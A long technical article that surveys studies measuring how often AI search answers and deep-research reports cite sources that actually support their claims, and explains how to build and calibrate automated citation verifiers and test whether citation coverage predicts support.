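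Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery also scored the credibility of the cited websites from 0 to 1, using a measure that combines expert and public ratings. The sites that AI Overviews cited averaged 0.732, against 0.611 for the ordinary search results on the same page. The researchers describe source quality and support for claims as largely independent, though they give no correlation. If they are right, an operator can't replace a support check with a list of trusted websites, because a model can misreport a good source as easily as a bad one.

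### AI Overviews on health questions

In *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), Agnoli, Barna and colleagues submitted 3,611 health questions to Google in September 2026 and got AI Overviews for 3,481. The questions came from HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of realistic health conversations. For each conversation, physicians had written a list of what a good answer should include and avoid.

The researchers treated each paragraph or bullet point as one statement and used HallOumi, an open-source classifier, to compare it only with the pages cited for it. In one case, a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child had bumped their head. The overview contained advice to keep the child awake, which appeared in none of the pages cited for it.

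| Type of statement | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Cited and supported | 5,735 | 23.8% |
| Cited and not supported | 6,440 | 26.8% |
| Cited, no support found, at least one page unreadable | 2,618 | 10.9% |
| Factual, with no citation | 4,996 | 20.8% |
| Headings and conversational text | 4,271 | 17.8% |

HallOumi rated 47.1% of the 12,175 cited statements it could score as supported. It was stricter than the human coders, and correcting for its errors raises the estimate to 56.7% (95% confidence interval 45.3% to 68.6%).

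Excluding headings and conversational text, 19,789 statements needed a citation and 14,793 had one, so coverage was 75%. Supported coverage was between 29% and 42%, depending on what the unreadable pages contained, or between 35% and 48% with the corrected support rate. An operator who saw only the 75% would greatly overestimate how much of the advice a reader could verify.

A presence check would have caught the 327 overviews that cited nothing. The share without citations rose from 6.4% for low-risk questions to 8.1% for medium-risk and 17.6% for high-risk ones. Agnoli and colleagues assigned these risk levels themselves, based on HealthBench's themes. Their high-risk group includes emergencies, where a poor answer could delay urgent care.

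Part of this rise is related to question length. Questions that produced uncited overviews averaged 73.5 words, compared with 40.5 for the others. Among single questions of 44 words or fewer, which are closer to ordinary searches, the uncited share rose only from 4.3% at low risk to 7.5% at high risk. Still, an operator would least want citations to disappear for long questions about emergencies.

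#### Support and medical quality

Agnoli and colleagues then removed the links and citation markers from the overviews and had GPT-4.1 grade them against the physicians' criteria. The share of supported statements in an overview was unrelated to its score for accuracy and completeness (rank correlation of 0.01, on a scale from -1 to 1). Overviews without any citations scored 40.4% of the available points, against 39.2% for those with citations.

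This doesn't show that sources have no effect on accuracy, because the physicians' criteria mostly penalize omissions. Even on the accuracy criteria, 89% of the lost points were for missing content and only 11% for stated errors. An answer can contain only supported statements and still leave out a warning that a physician wanted, and a support check would not detect the omission.

The comparison of cited and uncited overviews is also weak because the two groups answered different questions. Uncited overviews were more common for high-risk questions, where overviews scored better (52.4%) than on low-risk ones (26.7%), mainly because they usually gave emergency referrals correctly. The easier points from those referrals may have hidden a disadvantage of having no sources. On the short questions, the correlation between support and score was slightly positive (0.06).

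Citations on these health answers did not indicate how well the answers met the physicians' criteria. Agnoli and colleagues suggest three possible reasons. The cited pages may be out of date or differ from medical consensus, the model may answer mostly from what it learned in training, or it may write the answer first and look for matching citations afterwards. Their data can't distinguish between these explanations.

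### Why 11% and over 40% can both be right

Both studies examined the same Google product, five months apart. One found 11.0% of claims unsupported, while the other found 52.9% of cited statements unsupported, or 43.3% after the correction. The studies differ in almost every choice that affects the result.

| | Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery | Agnoli and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | Trending searches, more than a third of the overviews about sports | Health questions, half of them 31 words or longer |
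| Unit | Single fact | Paragraph or bullet point |
| Pages searched | All pages cited anywhere in the overview | Only pages cited for that statement |
| Judge | Language model that accepts vague support | Classifier stricter than human coders |
| Claim without a citation | Checked like any other | Counted separately |
| Unreadable page | Claim may count as unsupported | Statement left out if no other cited page supports it |

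The choice of which pages to check a claim against matters most for anyone checking citations. Suppose an overview gives the dose of a medicine and cites one page for it, but the dose appears only on another page, which the overview cites for a different claim. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery would count the dose as supported because one of the overview's sources contains it. Agnoli and colleagues would count it as unsupported because a reader who follows the citation won't find it. The first method is better for finding invented facts, but the second is better for judging citations and is the one to compare with a coverage count.

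Harder questions probably explain part of the gap, but health as a topic does not. In the study of trending searches, health claims had the highest support of any category, at 94.8%, although only 74 overviews were about health. Oumi, the company behind HallOumi, had earlier used the same classifier on other AI Overviews. Agnoli and colleagues give its result as 67% supported, 20 points higher than their own. Within their study, however, support fell only from 52.2% for the least complex questions to 46.3% for the most complex. Complexity there means the number of criteria the physicians wrote, a rough measure of how hard a question is to answer from sources.

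Counting by statement instead of by fact can raise or lower the share of an answer that counts as unsupported. Agnoli and colleagues pass a statement, such as a bullet point, if at least half of its factual sentences pass. Suppose a bullet point has two sentences with five facts each, and one fact in each sentence is unsupported. Only 20% of its facts are unsupported, but a strict judge would fail both sentences, so the whole bullet point would count as unsupported. If a bullet point instead has two sentences with one fact each, and one of those facts is unsupported, it passes even though half of its facts are unsupported.

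The judges also erred in opposite directions. HallOumi disagreed with the human coders on 19 of 100 statements, and in 16 of these the humans had found support that it missed. The choice of judge can change the result even when the citations and instructions are identical. In *OpenBioRQ*, one AI judge rated 15.9% of the biomedical citations as pointing to the wrong paper, while a second rated 10.6% that way.

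Repeating an audit also won't produce the same answers. When Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery compared overviews for the same query on different days, only 0.24% of the pairs cited exactly the same set of pages. Martinez's survey of 45 studies, *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), describes similar instability in four search engines, even when queries were repeated within 24 hours. Martinez also warns that one product name can cover several configurations. A model that developers reach through an interface with a web tool may behave differently from the version on the public website. An audit of thousands of answers can still give a reliable average, but a check of ten answers is a poor guide to the answers users will get next week.

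### Whole answers and single statements

Error rates also differ greatly when researchers count whole answers. In *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested language models with a system called SourceCheckup. According to their preprint, *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (2024), the system writes a question based on a medical reference text and puts it to a model. It then splits the response into statements and has another model judge whether each cited source supports each statement. An earlier round covered five models, 1,200 questions and more than 40,000 pairs of statements and sources, according to Stanford HAI's *Generating Medical Errors*. The judging model agreed with a consensus of physicians more often than the physicians agreed with one another.

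*Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) summarizes a published study of seven models in which 50% to 90% of responses were not fully supported by the sources they cited. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of individual statements were unsupported.

The SourceCheckup range of 50% to 90% counts a response as a failure if even one of its statements lacks support. By the same measure, 58% of the AI Overviews that Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery verified failed, although only 11% of the claims did. A gate that blocked any answer with an unsupported claim would therefore have stopped more than half of those overviews. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery cite the SourceCheckup range as a share of statements, which makes the models it covers look much worse than they were.

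A well-known test by the Tow Center for Digital Journalism measured whether AI search tools can find the article a text came from, not whether a cited page supports a claim. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* reported in March 2025 that researchers ran 1,600 queries across eight tools, each giving an excerpt from a news article and asking for the article's headline, publisher, date and web address. The researchers criticized tools for linking to syndicated copies, for example, but a faithful copy would support a claim as well as the original.

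### Deep-research agents

Deep-research agents search the web in many steps, then write a long report with citations. *DeepTRACE* (Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested nine public search and deep-research systems on 303 questions. Some were debate questions, such as why alternative energy cannot replace fossil fuels, and the others came from experts in fields such as medicine and meteorology.

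For each answer, they built two grids with a row for each statement and a column for each listed source. One grid records which sources each statement cites, and the other records which sources support it, as judged by GPT-5 in about 80,000 comparisons. Comparing the two grids gives citation accuracy, their name for citation precision. A statement counts as unsupported only if no listed source supports it, whether or not the statement cites that source. The table gives the results for five deep-research modes and for GPT-5's ordinary web search.

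| System | Citations per statement | Citation accuracy | Relevant statements without support |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 deep research | 1.4 | 79.1% | 12.5% |
| YouChat deep research | 0.8 | 72.3% | 74.6% |
| GPT-5 web search | 0.4 | 31.4% | 58.9% |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 0.3 | 62.1% | 90.2% |
| Perplexity deep research | 0.2 | 58.0% | 97.5% |
| Gemini deep research | 0.2 | 50.3% | 53.6% |

The apparent relationship between more citations and fewer unsupported statements depends on one system, GPT-5 deep research, which had the most citations per statement and the fewest unsupported statements. The correlation between the two measures is -0.76 across all systems, but shrinks to -0.10 when GPT-5 deep research is excluded.

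YouChat's results show how a high citation count can mislead. It had almost one citation per statement, and 72.3% of its citations were accurate, but three quarters of its relevant statements had no support from any listed source. The accurate citations may have clustered on a few statements, or on text that did not address the question. YouChat also listed 57 sources per answer on average but cited only about a third of them in the text, so counting listed sources instead of in-text citations would have been even more misleading.

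The exact percentages are uncertain. GPT-5 was both the judge and the model behind the best result, so its judgments may have been biased toward its own writing. In a sample of 100, its judgments of whether sources supported statements had a correlation of 0.62 with human judgments, which Venkit and colleagues call moderate agreement. About 15% of the pages were unreadable, and a statement that relied only on one of them would count as unsupported. The paper also gives two figures for Gemini's citation accuracy, 50.3% in the results table and 40.3% in the text.

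#### Working links and unsupported facts

Onweller and colleagues published the most detailed comparison from 2026, covering 14 models and 130 research queries. They checked whether each cited link worked, whether the page was on the same topic as the sentence citing it, and whether it supported the sentence's facts. A language model made the last two judgments. The researchers calibrated its fact checks by reviewing 50 to 100 of them by hand.

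For each of the 11 closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of pages were on topic, but the share of citations that supported the facts ranged from 39% to 77%. 99.3% of GPT-5 Mini's links worked, yet it had the lowest factual support of the 11.

Two of the researchers' choices probably lower the support figures. Their parser's backward rule can assign a citation to earlier sentences it wasn't meant to cover, and their judge counts uncertain cases as failures.

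Other benchmarks give different figures for similar systems. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) lists results from a benchmark of 100 PhD-level research tasks, where citation accuracy ranged from 78% for OpenAI's deep-research agent to 94% for Claude with search. On DRACO, which uses 100 tasks based on real requests to Perplexity, the best system scored 65% for citation quality. Onweller and colleagues took some of their queries from the first of these benchmarks, so harder questions probably aren't the only reason for the lower scores they found. The models and judging rules also differed.

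Their results also allow a rough test of citation presence. The share of queries with valid citations correlates positively with factual support across the 14 models (0.42), but negatively across the 11 closed models (-0.66).

The three open models explain the reversal. They produced valid citations for only 17% to 40% of queries, and two of them also had the lowest factual support. Among the closed models, the five that cited sources for every query had factual support between 39% and 59%, while Claude Opus 4.5 cited sources for 90% of queries and had the highest support, at 77%. Citation presence can therefore help identify a model that is bad at citing, but here it didn't help choose among models that usually cite. Neither correlation would transfer reliably to another set of models, because this set was so small and several of its models came from the same company. Both correlations are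 also across models, so they don't show whether a single model's better-cited answers have better support.

#### More searching, less support

Onweller and colleagues also varied how many tool calls, such as searches, two of the models could make before answering.

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4, facts supported | Claude Opus 4.6, facts supported |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
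| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

Throughout, at least 92% of links worked and at least 92% of pages were on topic. A company that let its agent search for longer could therefore see no change in its link checks while support for the claims fell sharply. Onweller and colleagues suspect that the models mix up facts when they have to combine too many sources. The drop differs so much between the two models that an operator would have to measure it for the model in use.

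Errors can also enter when one agent passes its findings to another. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* traced citation errors through three open multi-agent deep-research systems. In the system with a smaller model, agents invented content at every stage. In the two systems with stronger models, the main problem was wrong citations by the orchestrator, the agent that directs the others and assembles the report, rather than invented content from the earlier agents. Checking the research notes would miss those errors, so an operator has to check the citations in the finished report.

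## How to check that the cited text supports the claim

A program has to compare each claim in an answer with the text it cites to find out how much of the answer its sources support. The program rewrites the claim to make sense on its own, fetches the cited passage, uses a verifier to check whether the passage supports the claim, and combines the verdicts if the claim has several citations. The verifier can be anything from a text search to a large language model.

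### From a sentence to a verdict

The rewriting step replaces words such as "he" with what they refer to, as in the George Harrison example. Alternatively, the verifier can work this out from the surrounding text. Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello (2026), in *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search*, studied 11,943 claims that Gemini 2.5 Pro had attributed to YouTube videos. They gave AI judges the text around each claim so they could, for example, replace "it" with "the treatment", but told the judges never to use that text as evidence.

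Giving the verifier more context can also cause errors. *AttributionBench* (Li, Yue and colleagues, 2024) combined seven datasets of claims that people had compared with their sources. GPT-3.5 did no better on them when its input also included the question or the full answer. It sometimes rejected a supported claim because the passage did not answer the question. It is therefore safer to rewrite the claim so that it makes sense on its own, and send the verifier only the rewritten claim and the passage. "Refunds arrive within three days", from the bookshop's answer, becomes "The bookshop's refunds arrive within three days". The rewriting step should add only what identifies the people, things and times in the claim, because any other addition would need support too.

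Passages can also lack context. One claim in AttributionBench is that Kellie Pickler won season 16 of *Dancing with the Stars*, and the extract reads "Pickler and her partner Derek Hough won the competition". The annotator marked the claim as unsupported because the extract doesn't make clear which Pickler won. A system that splits documents into passages should keep titles and full names with each passage.

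A RAG system can save the passages it gave the model, so fetching them is easy, but web pages are harder to fetch. Agnoli and colleagues tried up to six methods per page, from a direct download to an archived copy, and still could not read about 12% of the pages that AI Overviews cited. Many of the others were too long for their classifier, so the researchers cut each page into overlapping windows of 1,600 tokens (word fragments) and counted a sentence as supported if any window gave at least a 50% probability of support. This method uses the whole page but can miss evidence spread across distant parts. A long page also gives an unsupported sentence more chances to pass by mistake.

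Most verifiers then choose among the levels Liu and colleagues used. Full support means the source backs all the information in the statement, partial support means it backs some, and no support means it backs none. In *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025) put these levels into a short prompt for GPT-4o, along with a version of the "according to" test. They noticed that GPT-4o seemed to do better with one passage at a time than with several.

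Checking passages one at a time wrongly rejects some claims that need two sources. Splitting the claim often helps. "Cycling improves cardiovascular health and lowers cholesterol" becomes two claims, each of which can be checked against its own page. But if one page gives George Harrison's birth date and another gives an album's release date, the verifier needs both pages to confirm his age at the release. A program can check each citation alone and, if none gives full support, join the passages and check again. Agnoli and colleagues never joined pages, and Thakur and colleagues judged only the first citation in each sentence to save money, so both methods can reject a sentence that its citations support together.

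### What each type of verifier catches

| Verifier | Catches | Misses | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact quote matching | Invented or altered quotes | Real quotes that do not establish the claim | A text search |
| Entailment classifier | Passages that do not bear out the claim | Small details, and evidence outside the window it reads | One run of a small model per claim and passage |
| Language-model judge | The same, and it can name the type of failure | Some details, with a strictness that depends on the model and prompt | One or more calls to a larger model per claim |

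#### Exact quotes

Quote matching requires the model to copy the words that support each claim. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, built such a system on four clinical guidelines for heart disease and diabetes and tested 14 models on 222 questions. A program searched the cited section for each quote. It accepted exact matches, matches that differed only in details such as capital letters and symbols, and quotes with an ellipsis in the middle. Claude Haiku 4.5 copied 44.8% of its quotes exactly, but 69.0% passed under the looser rules. The ellipsis rule is the riskiest, because the missing words could include a condition such as "unless the patient is pregnant".

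Most of the models quoted accurately. Claude Opus 5 gave a genuine quote for 98.0% of its claims, but the quotes fully supported only 37.1% of them. One claim recommends counseling a patient to take 81 mg of aspirin a day from 12 weeks of pregnancy to reduce the risk of preeclampsia. The quote gives the dose and the benefit, but not the 12-week start. GPT-5.4 gave genuine quotes for 98.3% of its claims and fully supported 75.6%, so a quote check alone would have rated the two models about equally.

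Much of the missing evidence was in the guidelines. When another model searched the sections Opus 5 had read, it found enough evidence to raise the share of supported claims to 85.1%. Readers can't fully verify most of Opus 5's claims from the quotes alone, but they can verify many more by opening the cited sections. An operator has to decide whether the check is for readers who see only the quotes or for those who open the sections, and give the verifier the text those readers will see.

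Zhang and colleagues also tried a prompt that told the models to quote support for every point in a claim. Support improved for most models, while coverage and the accuracy of the quotes barely changed. An operator who tracked only coverage and quote accuracy would have missed the improvement.

#### Classifiers and language-model judges

An entailment classifier, such as the one in ALCE, can judge whether a text supports a claim about as well as a much larger general language model. On AttributionBench, Li and colleagues scored verifiers by macro-F1, which averages the F1 for supported and unsupported claims, so a verifier can't score well by marking every claim as supported. The table shows some of the results. Only the first group of datasets also supplied training examples for fine-tuning.

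| Verifier | First four datasets | Other three datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment model with 11 billion parameters | 72.2% | 80.5% |
| GPT-4, reasoning step by step | 73.3% | 78.9% |
| GPT-3.5, fine-tuned on AttributionBench | 77.7% | 81.9% |

Li and colleagues examined 321 errors by GPT-3.5, an old model whose mistakes are still instructive. In 66% of them, the model had missed a detail such as a number, date or name, or failed to draw a simple inference. In another 26.8%, the human annotator had more information than the model, often because the annotator had seen the whole web page and the model only an extract. Operators testing a verifier should therefore show human annotators exactly the text that the verifier gets.

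A language-model judge can also explain what is wrong with a claim. Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello used separate labels for claims that contradicted the video, overstated it, added details that weren't in it, or described events after its upload date. Invented details and overstatement were much more common than contradiction. Changing a judge's prompt can make it stricter or more lenient, as changing the threshold does for a classifier. When Li and colleagues told GPT-3.5 to check every detail strictly, it wrongly passed fewer claims but wrongly failed more, with little overall gain.

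### How often verifiers agree with people

Agnoli and colleagues' classifier, HallOumi, gave the same verdict as human coders on 81 of 100 statements. But the coders passed 67 statements and the classifier passed 54, and two judges with those pass rates would agree on about 51 of the 100 by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement above chance by the maximum possible agreement above chance, which here gives (81 − 51) / (100 − 51), or 0.61. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance.

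The largest comparison comes from TREC, a long-running series of tests for search systems organized by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). For the 2024 test, Thakur and colleagues compared GPT-4o with NIST's assessors on answers from 45 systems. Across 6,742 pairs of sentences and passages, GPT-4o and the assessor chose the same level of support, out of three, only 56% of the time. The largest problem they reported was that GPT-4o chose "partial" where the assessor chose "none", which happened for 15.1% of pairs. If partial support counts as a failure, agreement is about 74%, calculated from their published figures.

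Agreement was higher, at 72%, in a second set of 4,165 pairs, where the assessors saw GPT-4o's label before choosing their own. Some of the increase may come from assessors accepting labels they would not have chosen themselves.

The assessors made mistakes too. Thakur and colleagues had another person judge 537 pairs on which GPT-4o and an assessor disagreed. On the pairs from the first set, this person agreed with GPT-4o 51% of the time and with the assessor 31%. Assessors had overlooked evidence in the middle or at the end of passages, and sometimes seemed to rely on what they already knew. GPT-4o had confused police with security specialists, and sometimes ignored the end of a sentence. Verifiers are usually tested against human verdicts, but the verdict of a single hurried reader is a weak standard.

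Verifiers are better at ranking systems than at measuring how well their answers are supported. Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track*, repeated the comparison with assessors using GPT-OSS 120B, a model with downloadable weights. It ranked the systems in much the same order as the assessors did, but gave nearly all of them higher scores. The best system scored 0.84 with the assessors and 0.95 with the model, and another scored 0.41 with the assessors and 0.68 with the model. Such a verifier can help an operator choose between two versions of a system, but its raw score can greatly overstate how many sentences have support.

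Several newer papers report higher agreement. *FACTUM* (2026) used a language model to label citations in long RAG answers, *Verified Misguidance* (2026) used one to classify several kinds of citation failure in AI search, and *LegalCiteTrust* (2026) tested one on citations in Chinese legal research reports.

| Work | Verifier | Human check | Kappa with people | Kappa between people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
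| Agnoli and colleagues | HallOumi, 8 billion parameters | 100 statements | 0.61 | Not measured |
| *FACTUM* | Llama 3.1, 70 billion parameters | 100 judgments | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| *Verified Misguidance* | GPT-4o mini | 200 items for each of five tasks | 0.79 to 0.88 | At least 0.81, on a related measure |
| *LegalCiteTrust* | A language-model judge | Sample labeled by an expert | 0.82 | |
| Zhang and colleagues | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 70 claims | 0.81 and 0.86 | 0.85 |

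In the bottom row, the judge agreed with each of two people about as well as the two people agreed with each other. However, it compared claims with short quotes, which is easier than searching a web page. The legal judgments also covered whether a source existed and whether it applied to the case. Kappa depends on the mix of easy and hard cases in the sample too, so the table can't show how much of the improvement over the TREC result comes from better models.

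*CiteGuard* (Choi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports 68.1% accuracy for its citation checker, close to the 69.2% that humans achieved. But the test measures how well the checker identifies the paper a human author would cite for a given text. A paper can support a claim without being the one the author chose, so these figures don't show how well the checker judges support.

#### Similar agreement, different support rates

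Two AI judges can agree well with people and still report very different support rates. Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello used Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.2 as judges. All three agreed with the human annotator at least 90% of the time on a sample of 101 claims. But in the full audit, they found between 3.7% and 18.7% of claims unsupported, with Grok the most lenient and GPT-5.2 the strictest. When most claims are supported, a small difference in how often judges wrongly reject supported claims can change the reported unsupported share several times over.

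A judge might also favor answers from its own model family. *Automatic Evaluation of Attribution by Large Language Models* (2023) found that GPT-4 judged about 85% of a set of citations correctly, but warned that the result could be biased because GPT-4 had also powered the search engine that wrote the answers. Zhang and colleagues compared their judge with two from other companies and found no sign of this. An operator can run the same test by having a second company's model recheck a few hundred verdicts.

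### Hard cases

#### Partial support

The TREC tests give half a point for partial support. On that scale, ten partly supported sentences score the same as five supported and five invented ones, although a reader would handle the two answers very differently. A better check records how many claims fall into each level of support and counts only full support toward supported coverage.

The right fix depends on why a quote only partly supports a claim. Of the claims by Claude Opus 5 that lacked full support, 347 added something that the quote did not contain, and 40 made a recommendation sound stronger than it was. If a claim adds a detail, the system can look for another passage that supports it or delete the detail. If a claim overstates a recommendation, it needs weaker wording, and more citations won't fix it.

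#### Numbers and dates

Since verifiers often overlook details, a program can separately check whether each number in a claim appears in the cited text. Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello measured this when they looked for features of unsupported claims. The check takes almost no compute, but it can pass unsupported claims and flag supported ones. For example, the bookshop's "three days" would pass because the source contains the word "three" in "three to five working days".

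A checker can also reject a claim that the cited text supports, as in an example from AttributionBench. The claim is that Ireland last qualified for the World Cup in 2002. The extract says that by 2026 it will be 24 years since Ireland last played in the finals, which gives 2002. GPT-3.5 rejected the claim, and Li and colleagues thought the extract could not establish it. A number missing from the extract is therefore a reason to send the claim to a better verifier rather than to fail it outright.

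Relative dates cause similar trouble. The meaning of "last year" depends on when the source was written, so the verifier should see the publication date along with the passage.

#### Pages that cannot be opened

If the program can read only one of a claim's two cited pages, that page may be enough to support the claim. If it isn't, the other page still might support it. Leaving these undecided claims out of the support rate, as Agnoli and colleagues did, assumes that unreadable pages support claims as often as readable ones do. That may not be true of sites that block automated visitors, so anyone reporting the rate should also give the number of claims left out.

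#### Sources that disagree

Suppose the bookshop's document 1 allows returns within 30 days, but document 4, a newer notice that the system also retrieved, allows only 14. If the answer gives 30 days and cites document 1, every verifier described here would pass it, and so would a reader who followed the citation.

Checking only the cited text will rarely reveal such conflicts, because a model is unlikely to cite a passage that contradicts what it has just written. Zhang and colleagues' judge labeled just 2 of 7,049 claims with genuine quotes as contradicted. To find these conflicts, the program has to compare each claim with the passages that the answer did not cite. The bookshop retrieved four documents, so this takes three more checks per claim. The verifier also needs a label for contradiction, because "no support" covers both a page that contradicts the claim and one that is irrelevant.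 The program should record a conflict separately from missing support, since the cited document may still be the right one.

### Correcting a measured rate for verifier errors

Agnoli and colleagues corrected HallOumi's observed support rate of 47.1% using the 100 statements that they had checked by hand.

| | Classifier: supported | Classifier: not supported | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People: supported | 51 | 16 | 67 |
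| People: not supported | 3 | 30 | 33 |
| Total | 54 | 46 | 100 |

The classifier passes 51 of the 67 supported statements, a sensitivity of 76.1%. It rejects 30 of the 33 unsupported statements, a specificity of 90.9%, and wrongly passes the other three (9.1%).

Let *t* be the true share of supported statements. The share that the classifier passes combines correct and mistaken passes:

observed share = sensitivity × *t* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *t*)

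Solving for *t* gives a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

*t* = (observed share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With the numbers above, *t* = (0.471 + 0.909 − 1) / (0.761 + 0.909 − 1) = 0.380 / 0.670, or 56.7%.

The 95% confidence interval runs from 45.3% to 68.6%. Before the correction it was narrower, 46.1% to 48.2%, because it didn't account for the classifier's errors. Nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the small number of hand-checked statements, so running the classifier on more overviews would hardly help. Four times as many hand checks would roughly halve the interval. Li and colleagues put the cost of crowd workers at about $15 an hour, with around 15 examples checked in that time, so 300 more checks would cost about $300. Medical or legal experts would cost much more.

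The formula works only if the verifier makes errors at the same rate in the full set as in the hand-checked sample. Sensitivity measured on short product questions may not apply to long medical ones. How people choose the sample also matters. Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello picked equal numbers of claims that one judge had passed and failed, to get enough examples of the rarer verdict. But sensitivity and specificity calculated directly from such a sample would be wrong, because failed claims make up a much larger share of the sample than of the full set.

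With a sample like that, it is better to work out how often each verdict is right. In the table above, people found support for 51 of the 54 statements that the classifier passed and for 16 of the 46 that it failed. Weighting those shares by the classifier's pass and fail rates in the full set gives 0.471 × 51/54 + 0.529 × 16/46, or 62.9%. This is six points above the other estimate because the classifier passed 54% of the sample but 47.1% of the full set. Both estimates lie well within the confidence interval.

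The correction fixes the average but not the individual verdicts. If 56.7% of statements have support, about a quarter of those that HallOumi marks as unsupported are false alarms. The proportion would be much higher for a system with support for 95% of its statements. If HallOumi's error rates stayed the same, it would mark about 27 of every 100 statements as unsupported, and about 23 of those 27 would be false alarms.

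### Checking every answer or only a sample

Quote matching is fast enough to run on every answer. A classifier is too, if the passages are short and already stored, as they are in most RAG systems. Google Cloud's grounding service, for example, responds in under half a second.

Reading whole web pages takes much longer. Agnoli and colleagues ran HallOumi for about a week on one consumer graphics card to check 3,154 overviews with citations. If the card was busy the whole time, each overview took about three minutes. Newer hardware would be faster, but most of the work is reading every window of every cited page. A program can avoid much of that work by storing the passages the model received.

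The cheaper checks should run first because they leave fewer sentences for the verifier. In the bookshop's answer, three of the six factual sentences have already failed because they have no resolvable citation, so the verifier only has to check the other three. A research report with 100 cited claims needs at least 100 judgments, or 300 if the operator takes the majority of three verdicts per claim, as Zhang and colleagues did. Running the calls in parallel shortens the wait but costs the same.

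A language-model judge can therefore check every answer when users already expect to wait, as they do for a research report, or when a mistake would cost more than the check. This is harder for a chatbot that displays its answer word by word, because checking the whole answer first would delay the display. The operator can instead run a classifier on each sentence as the model finishes it, and later run the slower judge on a sample of answers.

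That sample should be drawn at random from all the claims, not only from those that the classifier has failed, even though most of the errors are there. In Agnoli and colleagues' 100 statements, sending the judge only the failed claims could have corrected the 16 false alarms, but it would have missed the 3 unsupported statements that the classifier had passed.

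## How to test whether coverage predicts support in a given system

An operator who wants to count citations instead of checking support should first take a sample of answers, have people label whether each claim is supported, and compare the labels with the coverage scores for the same answers.

### The sample and the labels

Before paying for labels, the operator should check how much coverage varies. If 95% of answers have full coverage, a rule that flags incomplete coverage can flag at most 50 answers in 1,000. If 200 of those 1,000 answers are bad, the rule misses at least 150 of them.

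If coverage varies, the sample should include all the main topics and the full range of coverage scores. The labelers should compare each claim with everything the system retrieved, without seeing the citation markers. If they looked only at cited sources, uncited claims would fail automatically, and the test would be circular.

Xu and colleagues found that models which left more statements uncited got lower citation ratings, with a correlation of -0.63. But the rating penalizes missing citations, and each data point is the average for one model on one dataset, so the correlation doesn't show whether a single answer's coverage predicts its support. An operator who also wants to know how good the existing citations are can record their quality as a second label.

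An answer counts as bad if it contains a material unsupported claim, meaning one that could change what the user does. A wrong refund deadline is material for the bookshop's customers, while the year the shop opened usually isn't. The operator should write this rule down, with examples, before labeling starts.

Labeling answers is expensive. Xu and colleagues paid $31.50 per answer for three independent annotations, and the answers were only about two sentences long. At that rate, labeling 1,000 answers would cost $31,500. Thakur and colleagues judged only each sentence's first citation, which let them include more topics. Including more topics matters here too, because coverage may predict support on one topic and not on another.

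AI labels are cheaper than human labels but less reliable. Ding, Nannapaneni and De la Cruz Weinstein (2026), in *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?*, had Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4 label 160 claims that people had already judged. The two models agreed closely with each other (kappa 0.83) but only moderately with the people (about 0.47), so agreement between models doesn't show that their labels are correct. They matched the human labels 93% and 88% of the time on short factual claims, but only 58% and 63% of the time on a set of expert questions.

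AI labels can also be too lenient. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, researchers and a language model agreed 69% of the time on whether a claim had full support. In 85% of the disagreements, the model passed a claim that the researchers had rejected. An operator using labels like these would undercount bad answers.

### A worked example

Suppose the labelers find that 200 of 1,000 answers contain a material unsupported claim. The operator tests a rule that flags any answer with coverage below 80%.

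| | Flagged (coverage below 80%) | Passed (coverage 80% or higher) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad answers | 60 | 140 | 200 |
| Good answers | 80 | 720 | 800 |
| Total | 140 | 860 | 1,000 |

The rule's precision, the share of flagged answers that are bad, is 60 of 140, or 43%. Flagging 140 answers at random would have found about 28 bad ones, so coverage carries some information. But the rule flags only 30% of the bad answers, and the other 140 bad answers pass. Of the answers that pass, 16% are bad, compared with 20% of all answers, so a pass is only weak evidence that an answer is good.

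Precision depends on how common bad answers are. The likelihood ratio measures the rule itself by dividing the share of bad answers it flags by the share of good answers it flags:

likelihood ratio = (60 / 200) / (80 / 800) = 30% / 10% = 3

A ratio of 1 would mean a flag gives no information. Here a flag triples the odds that an answer is bad, from 0.25 (200:800) to 0.75, a probability of 43%. If only 5% of answers were bad, the same ratio would raise the probability to 14%, and about six of every seven flags would be false alarms.

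A larger sample also gives a more precise estimate of the ratio. With 1,000 answers, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2.2 to 4.0. With 100 answers in the same proportions, it would run from about 1.2 to 7.7, so the rule could be nearly useless or good.

The operator can also try other thresholds. The middle row below shows the rule from the example, and the other two rows use invented numbers consistent with it.

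| Flag if coverage is below | Bad answers flagged (of 200) | Good answers flagged (of 800) | Precision | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20 | 10 | 67% | 8.0 |
| 80% | 60 | 80 | 43% | 3.0 |
| 100% | 110 | 290 | 28% | 1.5 |

Very low coverage is a strong sign of a bad answer in this example, but it is rare. Flagging every answer with a missing citation catches more than half of the bad answers but also raises 290 false alarms.

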